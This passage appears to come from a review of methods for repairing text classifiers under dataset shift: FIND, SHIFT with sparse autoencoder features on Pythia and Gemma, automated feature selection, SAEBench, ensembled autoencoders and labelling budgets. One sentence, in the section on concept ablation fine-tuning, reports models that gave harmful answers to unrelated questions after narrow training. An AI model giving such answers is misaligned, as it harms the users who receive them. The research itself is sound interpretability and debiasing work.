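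For text, the researchers read the word clouds themselves. They examined Toxic-BERT, a detector already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. With a sparse layer, non-toxic words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for the features that detect toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, a version trained to remove this bias, such words no longer appeared in those clouds but made up 43% of the clouds for non-toxic features, so the training had reversed the bias. Adding "christianity" to the end of one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, and the model then classified it as non-toxic.

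The sparse layer thus exposed a fault that the designers of the debiased model had missed. Wong and colleagues use sparse layers to diagnose models by finding spurious correlations, constructing altered inputs that change a prediction, and identifying patterns behind errors. But they don't measure how much accuracy a model regains on a new source after people disable some of the features, so their results can't be compared with the 56% and 4% for FIND.

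Sparsity also does not solve two of FIND's problems. The extractor is unchanged, so a feature that mixes two patterns still mixes them. The sparsity penalty selects the features that best predict the training labels, whether they are spurious or genuine. In Toxic-BERT it kept the features that responded to identity words. If a developer disables such a feature and refits the sparse layer, the procedure can pick a substitute from the hundreds that remain.

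### What replaced these networks

The networks FIND works on were already modest when it appeared. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes the framework as a way to debug "simple deep text classifiers". The public code from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues supports only convolutional networks, with support for recurrent networks and possibly transformers, such as BERT, planned for later.

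Only two of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used BERT or RoBERTa. One of them, *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), shares two authors with FIND. *HILDIF* debugs BERT by showing people the training examples that most influenced a prediction. It finds these with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. People score how relevant the examples are, and the developer uses the scores to create more training data. This avoids interpreting 768 features, but it goes back to judging one prediction at a time.

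In a December 2021 talk based on the survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni are credited with a list of open problems that includes adding new knowledge to a model, comparing results across papers and using these methods in deployed systems. Handling the product reviews required new knowledge, which a mask cannot add.

King's College London NLP's *Trustworthy AI* describes how language research then moved from training models such as BERT on each task to prompting. A prompted model receives a description of the task along with the text, so one model can handle many tasks. It answers by choosing words, using output weights that all its tasks share, rather than through a final layer with one row of weights per class. Masking a column to repair sentiment classification could therefore also affect translation or summarising. FIND's procedure still applies directly when a developer trains a probe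 on a language model's activations. But those activations have far more than 30 dimensions, and later work edits sparse autoencoder features instead.

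## SHIFT: researchers remove features from a language-model classifier

Masking a probe's inputs one at a time, as in FIND, works only if people can tell what each input means, and in a language model they seldom can. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) first rewrite the model's activations as features that people can read, then remove the features that are irrelevant to the task. They call the method SHIFT, for "spurious human-interpretable feature trimming". Despite its name, SHIFT is a repair method, not a kind of dataset shift.

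### Why single neurons are hard to judge

A neuron here means one number in a model's internal vector. Marks and colleagues show two neurons that strongly affected a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token containing capital letters or numbers. The other was positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others, in which the researchers found no common theme. An editor cannot tell from these patterns whether either neuron belongs in the classifier.

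The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few concepts occur at once. In this invented example, two neurons represent three kinds of word.

| Word in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing word | 1 | 0 |
| Female pronoun | −0.5 | 0.87 |
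| Academic word | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose an editor wants the classifier to ignore pronouns. Switching off neuron 1 erases the nursing signal, and switching off neuron 2 gives female pronouns and academic words the same activation, (−0.5, 0), so neither edit removes only the pronoun signal. A text with "she" and "nurse" has the activation (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the first two rows. Subtracting the pronoun's whole pattern leaves (1, 0), which is the nursing signal.

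### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

To subtract a pattern, the editor has to know it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such patterns from unlabelled text. It writes each activation x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, is the strength of feature i in this activation. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error term, the part of x that the features do not reproduce. In the example above, the three strengths are 1, 1 and 0, and b and ε are zero.

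Training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ × Σ fᵢ(x)

The second term penalises using many features at once, which pushes most strengths to zero. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for its word embeddings and three for each of its six layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features for an activation of 512 numbers, a ratio of 64 to 1. At the output of a layer, an average of only 54 to 108 features were active per token. The error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

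Raters found these SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, the 30 features with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, while the 30 neurons with the largest effects averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied answers.

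Researchers also have fewer units to read when they use SAE features instead of neurons. In a test on choosing the right verb form, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison favours the features somewhat, because some of the SAE error terms are kept alongside them, and each error term is a whole vector.

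### Estimating a feature's effect on the decision

The 19 SAEs have about 620,000 features in total, too many for anyone to read. Marks and colleagues therefore rank them by their effect on the classifier's loss, m, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The exact effect of removing a feature with strength a is

effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged)

Measuring this directly would require a separate run of the model for every feature and every text. The gradient ∂m/∂a, the rate at which the loss changes with a, gives an approximation:

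effect ≈ (0 − a) × ∂m/∂a

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model produce the gradients for all the features.

The approximation fails when the loss is far from a straight line. Suppose the correct class scores 3 points higher than the other, entirely because of one feature with strength 3. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.953. Removing the feature would lower that to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.64. But at a probability of 0.953, a small change in the feature barely changes the loss. The gradient is only −0.047, so the estimated effect is 0.14.

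Marks and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten equally spaced strengths between zero and the actual value. In the example, this gives an estimate of 0.71. In their tests on Pythia-70M, the single gradient was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where averaging helped considerably. They add up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a text, then average the totals over texts. The features with an effect above a cut-off form what they call the classifier's circuit.

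### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies from the FIND experiment, but used professors and nurses. They trained a probe on Pythia-70M's second-to-last-layer activations, averaged over each biography. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. This is a covariate shift in which half of the test biographies, those of female professors and male nurses, belong to groups absent from the training set.

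As in the theory section's example with a single training source, someone had to decide which cue to trust. SHIFT puts that decision into four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every feature on the training biographies and list those in the circuit.
2. Read each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the strength of each irrelevant feature to zero whenever the model runs.
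4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased training set.

The circuit contained 67 features. For each feature, the researchers read the passages from a large general text collection that activated it most strongly, and checked which words it made the language model more likely to produce. One feature responded to words about women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

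In the revised version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, using SAEs that Google had already published. They removed 43 of the 46 features in the model's circuit. In the table, the share of loss recovered is measured against an oracle trained on balanced data with profession labels.

| Classifier | Pythia accuracy | Share of loss recovered | Pythia worst group | Gemma accuracy | Share of loss recovered | Gemma worst group |
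|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | – | 24.4% | 67.7% | – | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 0% | 24.4% | 67.3% | −1% | 18.0% |
| Neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 44% | 41.5% | 65.1% | −10% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 69% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 82% | 86.7% |
| Features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 86% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 48% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 86% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 30% | 50.0% |
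| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 100% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 100% | 93.1% |

On Pythia, removing the features recovered 86% of the lost accuracy, and retraining recovered the rest. For the worst group, removal recovered 76%, and retraining raised the total to 96%. These recoveries are much larger than FIND's 4% on music reviews, and they are measured against a stricter reference than the original-source score used there.

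Marks and colleagues also report how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender. A rate of 50% means no relationship. On Pythia, the rate fell from 87.4% to 54.0% after the features were removed, and to 52.0% after retraining. Retraining could have made the classifier rely on gender again, because gender still predicted every training label. The rate stayed near 50%, which suggests that the edit removed most of the gender information the probe could use.

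Since the four groups are equal in size in the test, the profession and gender figures together show how the edit changed accuracy on different groups. The unedited Pythia classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, the groups in its training data, and about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%. The edit would therefore lower overall accuracy if female professors and male nurses made up less than about 6% of the incoming biographies, instead of half as in the test.

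### Neurons, keywords and features chosen with labels

The researchers tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and fixed each at its average. Even with this advantage, the edit recovered only 44% of the loss on Pythia. On Gemma, where they fixed 43 neurons, it lowered accuracy. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, as in the two-neuron example.

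The features chosen with labels are a check on the human judgements. When the researchers removed the 55 features in the Pythia circuit that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with their own choices. But any two selections of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, so the two selections could not differ much. The label-based choices also did not set a true upper limit, since the human choices gave better worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%. On Gemma, the label-based choices did better on both measures.

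Concept bottleneck probing does not require an SAE or inspection of features. The developer names relevant concepts in advance, here with 20 keywords such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The method measures how similar each biography's vector is to each keyword's vector, and trains a probe on only those 20 similarities. Because this method includes training, it is fair to compare it with SHIFT after retraining, which was more accurate by 9.8 points on Pythia and 4.8 points on Gemma.

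SHIFT's advantage over concept bottleneck probing almost disappears in a larger model. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on Gemma-2-9B. SHIFT with retraining reached 96.0% accuracy, concept bottleneck probing 94.7%, and the oracle 95.7%. In the worst group, concept bottleneck probing was slightly better than SHIFT, at 91.5% against 90.3%.

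Their results also confirm that removal alone does less in the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 77.1%, recovering 25% of the accuracy lost relative to the oracle. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment by Marks and colleagues, the edited classifier's answers matched gender only 51.5% of the time before retraining, so its remaining errors had little to do with gender. Only three features of the original circuit remained, and the probe's weights no longer suited the activations it received. Retraining restored the probe's accuracy by letting it use the profession information that remained elsewhere in the model.

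The experiment includes random removals, which FIND lacked, but they are a weak control. Removing random SAE features changed accuracy by less than half a point, presumably because most SAE features have no effect on how these biographies are classified. A stronger test would remove 55 random features from the 67 in the circuit and retrain the probe. The difference between the resulting accuracy and 93.1% would show how much the researchers' interpretation of the features contributed.

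### How far the result applies to shift in service

Gender in these biographies is an unusually easy cue to remove because so much of it is in individual words. The online critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing only ten features at Pythia's embedding layer, before the model has combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%.

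The critique's author then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the biased set without an SAE. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. It used an earlier layer of Pythia than the one Marks and colleagues used. On their layer, the same method reached only 86.5% accuracy, and a developer without balanced data would not know which layer to choose.

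In a comment published with the critique, the commenter accepts that word deletion matches SHIFT here and says SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to word deletion. The commenter still sees one advantage in SHIFT, because it can expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a developer must know about a cue before deleting it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives an example of such a discovery. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two classes well but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. But they could have reached the same conclusion without an SAE, because an ordinary probe on the same task was also most active on punctuation.

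Marks and colleagues built the gender correlation into the training data and judged the features themselves, so the SHIFT experiment did not test whether people can discover an unknown shift. Someone who knows that gender is the problem will easily recognise a feature for "née" as irrelevant. With an unknown shift, the editor would have to judge features without that hint and also consider their stability. The researchers acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently, but they did not measure how much their own judgements varied.

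Many layers of Gemma-2-2B gave equally accurate probes on the biased data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the layer whose unedited probe transferred worst. This gave SHIFT the most room to improve, but the unedited score of 67.7% partly reflects that choice and is a poor guide to the loss a developer would typically face. Deployed classifiers also rarely encounter a shift in which one cue goes from perfectly matching the label to being unrelated to it while the classes stay equal in size.

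Removing SAE features can have different effects on different tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing features from Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, and that the model still recognised the demographic associations of names. But when the researchers chose features by their estimated effect on a task about education levels, removing them increased bias. Crowd workers' edits also increased bias in FIND's abuse detector.

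### What remains in the error term

An editor can read and remove only what the SAE has captured. SHIFT leaves the error term in the activation, so any gender information in that term still reaches the probe. Removing the error terms as well is not a safe alternative, because removing them from the layer outputs in the verb experiment severely disrupted the model.

Some evidence suggests that the error term contains usable information. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with SAEs specialised for a narrow subject area, using labels instead of human judgement to choose the features. These SAEs raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5% and profession accuracy by 1.7% compared with a general-purpose SAE. Their additional features accounted for some of the variance that the general-purpose SAE had left in its error term.

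Some features in the published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are active almost only on the marker that opens every text. These features can have large effects on the model's output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them, so they left them in place.

Editors also need an SAE for their particular model, and training one takes a lot of compute. Newer designs reduce the amount needed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found, with an automated version of SHIFT, that a single improved SAE can perform well where the original method used many. Yin and colleagues made ranking the features faster by replacing the gradient estimates with a sparse regression that predicts the label from the features of one layer. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds instead of 908 and gave similar accuracy after retraining. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading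 features, and the researchers still picked out the gender features by hand.

### Inspecting a text classifier in 2026

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that shows developers a text classifier's SAE features alongside its predictions and errors. The paper's example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The SAE has 6,144 features, exactly eight of which are active on each token.

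SAEfarer ranks features by how often the classifier makes a given error on the articles that activate them. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix from only the articles in which at least one token activates the feature. If 200 articles activate a feature, and the classifier mislabels 30 science and technology articles among them as business, the feature scores 15% for that error. The user can sort features by any such error, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and type in a new text to see whether it activates the feature.

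Five PhD students who study model interpretation each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. On a standard usability questionnaire, they rated the tool 79 out of 100 on average, which corresponds to "good". They also described problems that could affect decisions about which features to remove. Some features had no clear meaning or did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. The displayed passages were sometimes too short to show whether the classifier or the human label was wrong.

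Reading only a feature's strongest activations can also mislead an editor. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose strongest activations are all on text about the Space Shuttle. It also responds, more weakly, to "shuttled" in an article about a neglect case and to an aircraft carrier named Enterprise. Setting the feature to zero would affect all of these texts, including ones the editor had never seen.

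The rankings show which features accompany errors, but those features may not cause them. SHIFT's effect estimates test for causation more directly, as does the text-editing test by Ravuru and Srivastava. Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava run a check that takes less work, using examples where a cue is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the cue becomes a candidate for the full test. Kerrigan and colleagues did not remove any features or test the classifier on a new source, so their study is evidence about inspection but not repair.

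*C²R* (2026) tested whether people can predict when a feature will be active. Three independent annotators examined 30 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and made 450 predictions each. They agreed with a language model, GPT-5-mini, on 97.3% of the predictions, and scores based on human and model predictions had a correlation of 0.74. The high agreement suggests that people and language models interpret features in similar ways, but predicting when a feature is active does not show whether it belongs in a classifier.

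No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked independent people to choose which SAE features to remove from a text classifier and then measured the classifier's accuracy on text from a new source. The closest case is still the 2020 FIND study, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged much smaller networks.

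## Studies that replace the human judge

In SHIFT, researchers examined 67 features and chose 55 to remove. The recovered accuracy may have come from their judgement, or from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had already put much of the gender information into separate features. If the separation was responsible, software could choose the features instead. Several studies have tried this, mostly to test SAE quality quickly rather than to repair classifiers.

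### A language model reads the features

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to judge features in place of a person. The software lists the features that most influence a probe trained on biased biographies. For each feature, Claude receives the five passages that activate it most strongly, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. Claude summarises both, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list. The software removes the influential features that Claude rates as unrelated to profession.

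The researchers compared Claude's ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between Claude and the researchers was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If each judged half of the features to be related to a concept, they would agree on 50% of features by chance, and these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79%. The researchers had labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after studying the disagreements, so agreement on new features may be lower. They did not measure how often two people agree, so a second person might have agreed with them no more often than Claude did.

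Claude's typical mistake was to give a 0 to a feature that was related to a concept, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation. When Claude misses a relation, the software deletes useful evidence if its rule is to remove everything unrelated to the profession, or leaves part of the spurious cue in place if its rule is to remove only what is related to gender.

### Choosing features with a second probe

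The same work also tests a faster method that needs no judge. The researchers train a second probe to predict the unwanted signal, here gender, and score each feature by

(v · w) × (average strength when the signal is present − average strength when it is absent)

where v is the feature's direction and w holds the probe's weights. Suppose v · w is 0.5 for a feature that responds to "she", and its average strength is 2.0 in biographies of women and 0.2 in biographies of men. Its score is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. A feature for full stops with an average strength of 3.0 in both groups scores zero, whatever its direction. The software removes the features whose scores are furthest from zero.

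This method needs labels that may not be available in a real repair. In the biased training set, gender matches profession exactly, so a gender probe trained on it would rank features for "nurse" alongside features for "she". Separating the two requires gender-labelled texts about female professors or male nurses. A developer who has such texts could instead label them by profession and train the classifier on them directly, which is how researchers build the oracle. The method makes most sense when labelling the unwanted signal takes much less work than labelling the task, as when a search for pronouns can label gender.

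Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81. SAEs that scored well with the judge usually scored well without it, which is enough for comparing SAEs. This does not show that the two methods recover equal shares of the loss, because halving every score obtained with the judge would not change the correlation.

The table gives the best accuracy that the researchers reached with any SAE, on test sets in which gender and profession are unrelated.

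| Model | Professions | Label to predict | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Profession | 72% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Profession | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Gender | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Gender | 69% | 94% |

For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, this roughly matches the 88.5% that Marks and colleagues reached with hand-picked features before retraining. Better SAEs account for part of the result. On the original task, a single SAE of a newer design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per token, reached 90%, compared with 88% for the older collection of SAEs across many parts of the model.

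The Gemma rows report the reverse experiment. Probes on Gemma relied mostly on profession, so the researchers removed the profession features and measured how well the probe then predicted gender. This shows that the SAE separates the two signals, but it is not a useful repair because it removes the profession signal.

It also shows how much the loss depends on the probe's training. Gender and profession point to the same answer on half of the test biographies and to opposite answers on the other half, where each prediction can match only one of them. A probe's profession and gender accuracies can therefore add up to at most 150%. The Gemma probe trained in large batches had a gender accuracy below 55%, so its profession accuracy could have been about 95% without any editing. The researchers switched to smaller batches to make the probe rely on both signals, since otherwise there would have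 been little to repair.

Removal can work even when nobody could read the features. In a related test, the researchers removed the features for one class, such as dentists, and checked whether probes for other classes kept their accuracy. An untrained SAE with random weights did relatively well without the judge, even though about 9,000 of its features were active at once, far too many for a person to make sense of. A good score without a judge is weak evidence that people could have made the same repair by reading the features.

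### SAEBench and the Amazon reviews

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, drop the human judge and use the second probe alone to choose features. They justify this by reporting that both people and a language model found the probe's choices interpretable and relevant. Their score is the share of loss recovered, measured against an oracle trained on the intended label. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, usually removing 20 features because a person could still inspect that many.

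The benchmark uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, such as books paired with CDs and vinyl, or software paired with electronics. For the reviews, the task is to identify the product category, and sentiment is the spurious cue that perfectly matches the category in training. FIND had the reverse setup, with sentiment as the task and product-specific vocabulary as the unwanted cue. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether automatic removal would help a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews to classify music reviews.

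Karvonen and colleagues publish their scores as charts, and their text gives no separate figure for the Amazon reviews. They report that the best design, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features together, outperformed the others by 30% to 40% on spurious correlation removal. The earlier automated study also tested Amazon reviews, but only on Gemma-2-2B, and reported the same pattern as on biographies. It left out Pythia-70M because probes on that model identified the product category poorly.

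Most SAE designs recovered less of the loss when Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, though the Matryoshka SAE generally improved. They suggest that larger SAEs split concepts into narrower ones. A single feature for women might become separate features for "she", "Mrs" and "née", so removing a fixed number of features removes less of the cue. Most designs still got worse with size when the researchers removed more features.

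The Matryoshka SAE was best at removing the cue but slightly worse than several others at reproducing activations, so an SAE that reproduces activations more accurately is not necessarily better for repair. Its advantage appeared on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M, so results for one model may not hold for another. Researchers still use the benchmark to test new designs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better scores than a standard SAE on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity tested.

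### Combining several autoencoders

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives figures for individual pairs of professions, which vary widely in a way that an average would hide. The study combined eight SAEs in two ways. In bagging, the SAEs differ only in their random starting weights. In boosting, the first SAE reproduces the activation and each later one reproduces the error left by the earlier ones. Boosting could therefore expose gender information that a single SAE leaves in its error term, where SHIFT cannot remove it.

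The table shows the share of loss recovered after the software removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender. The reference is an oracle trained on balanced data.

| Model and method | Professor, nurse | Architect, journalist | Surgeon, psychologist | Attorney, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, one SAE | 4% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Pythia-70M, boosting | 7% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, one SAE | 63% | 49% | 54% | 32% |
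| Pythia-160M, boosting | 78% | 80% | 75% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, one SAE | 41% | −39% | 21% | −13% |
| Gemma-2-2B, boosting | 59% | −53% | 42% | 24% |

Boosting improved on a single SAE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the gains on Pythia-70M were too small to matter. The 7% for professors and nurses is far below the 86% that SHIFT recovered on the same model before retraining. SHIFT removed 55 features from many parts of the model, whereas Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from one layer, and their scores rose when they removed more. The three models used different SAE designs, so the table does not show how model size affects the result.

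A negative score means that removal lowered accuracy. For architects and journalists on Gemma-2-2B, boosting lowered accuracy by about half the gap between the unedited probe and the oracle. That gap may have been small, because Gemma probes often rely mainly on profession, as the earlier study found. Features tied to gender may also carry evidence about the profession. A developer with only the biased training data would have no warning of the drop in accuracy.

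Removing a fixed number of features can also work poorly with bagging. On Pythia-70M, bagging eight SAEs recovered only 2% for professors and nurses, less than a single SAE did. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the eight SAEs are similar and contain many near-copies of each gender feature, so removing 20 features leaves others active.

### Autoencoders trained for the subject

*Decoding Dark Matter* further trains general-purpose SAEs on texts that resemble the task. For the biographies, the researchers used five examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a large general collection. They chose features by their effect on predicting gender in the balanced set. They tried between 1 and 200 features and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data.

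| SAEs for Pythia-70M | Accuracy after removal | Worst group | Accuracy after retraining | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| General, one eighth of the features | 80.5% | 48.6% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one eighth of the features | 89.6% | 78.8% | 93.2% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy shrinks to 0.5 points after the probe is retrained. The figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with features they chose by hand. When they used labels to choose features, worst-group accuracy was 62.9%. The first two rows may therefore compare different ways of choosing features as well as different SAEs.

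The smaller SAEs are more informative, since neither a person nor a program can choose a gender feature that the SAE lacks. The general version, with only an eighth of its features, could not remove the cue, and retraining did not help. Further training on relevant text restored most of the lost performance.

### Ranking features by regression

Yin and colleagues compare their regression method directly with SHIFT on three models. Their method does more than speed up the ranking. In SHIFT, the probe reads an activation that still contains the SAE's error term. Yin and colleagues instead train the classifier on the feature strengths themselves. They minimise

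prediction loss + λ × Σ |βᵢ|

where βᵢ is the weight on feature i. The error term never reaches the classifier. Each cell below gives overall accuracy followed by accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| Regression | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
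| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| Regression, retrained | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Oracle | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

Before retraining, regression recovered 92% of the lost accuracy on Pythia-70M, measured against the oracle, and SHIFT recovered 86%. The figures were 31% and 13% on Gemma-2-2B, and 43% and 25% on Gemma-2-9B. After retraining, the two methods were within about a point of each other. Yin and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as comparable and treat its speed as the main result.

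This study replaces the ranking step but not the human judge, who still picked out the gender features. On Gemma-2-9B, the regression listed 59 features instead of 71. At an assumed one minute per feature, reading the list would still take about an hour, 12 minutes less than the longer list.

### Removing directions during training

The edits so far act on a language model that has already learned to represent the unwanted concept. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove the concept while the model is learning a new task. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, they replace each activation x during training with

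x − (x · v) v

For example, if x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then x · v = 2 and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The model therefore cannot learn to use that direction during training and has to fit the labels in some other way. SHIFT instead removes the cue after the probe has learned to use it.

Two of the tasks contain a spurious cue throughout the training data. In one, the cue is gender. In the other, each prompt contains two multiple-choice questions on different subjects whose correct answers always match in training, so a model can fit the data by answering either question. The method steered models towards the intended rule in both tasks. In a third task, training on a narrow task had made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the method reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data.

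People chose the directions by reading the texts that activated each candidate. The candidates came from SAEs or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The method changes when the removal happens, but it still depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept.

### When nobody names the confounder

Automatic selection can match human selection on biographies if the confounder, a spurious cue correlated with the label, is known in advance. The evidence is mostly indirect because the automated studies used different SAEs and probes from the original study. In the closest comparison, by Marks and colleagues, features chosen using labels gave overall accuracy before retraining at least as high as features chosen by hand.

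These studies test only confounders that the researchers had identified beforehand. The second probe needs labels for the confounder. Yin and colleagues looked specifically for gender features. In the Amazon tests, the researchers created the link between sentiment and product category themselves.

The language-model judge comes closest to handling an unknown confounder, because a rule that removes every feature unrelated to the profession requires only a description of the task. But Claude's prompt listed "gender" as a concept, and the researchers had chosen pairs of professions for which the probe picked up both gender and profession. The rule also assumes that every relevant feature is stable, but some are not, such as criticism of the president when the task is to predict a politician's party.

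To compare people and a language model fairly, researchers would give both the same task description and the same list of features, without mentioning the confounder. Each would choose which features to remove. The researchers would score the edited classifiers on data from a source that neither had seen, with random removals from the same list as a control.

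## Simpler repairs and negative results

A developer can also address dataset shift without reading the classifier's features. They can label texts from the new source and retrain, retrain only the final layer, erase a known cue with a projection, or give the task to a prompted language model. Researchers have seldom compared these methods with human edits on the same texts, so most of the evidence comes from separate tests of each.

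### Labelling fresh texts

The most direct repair is to label a random sample from the new source and train on it. This works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because the new labels follow the new rule. The main question is how many labels it takes.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform Jev, a commercial model with no training on the task. Jev takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, was trained on labels from the same source as the test texts. It needed 100 to 250 labels to outperform Jev on hate speech, which had three classes, and 2,500 to 5,000 on requests to a home assistant, which had 64. On another set of requests, with 150 classes, it did not clearly outperform Jev even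 with all 14,939 training examples.

These budgets are somewhat optimistic because Iqbal and colleagues chose the best version of each classifier using a full development set, which for hate speech contained another 1,921 labelled comments.

If labeling a text takes 15 seconds, labeling 250 texts takes about an hour, roughly the combined time ten workers need to judge the 30 word clouds of a FIND network. Labeling 5,000 texts takes 21 hours, and finding 100 examples of self-harm by randomly sampling OpenAI's traffic would take about 460 hours.

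Labels from other sources are a poor substitute for labels from the target dataset. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on a large collection of hate speech datasets, then repeated the training without the dataset they would test it on. Across 15 classification tasks, the average score, mostly macro F1, was 71.0 out of 100 with the target dataset included and 58.0 without it.

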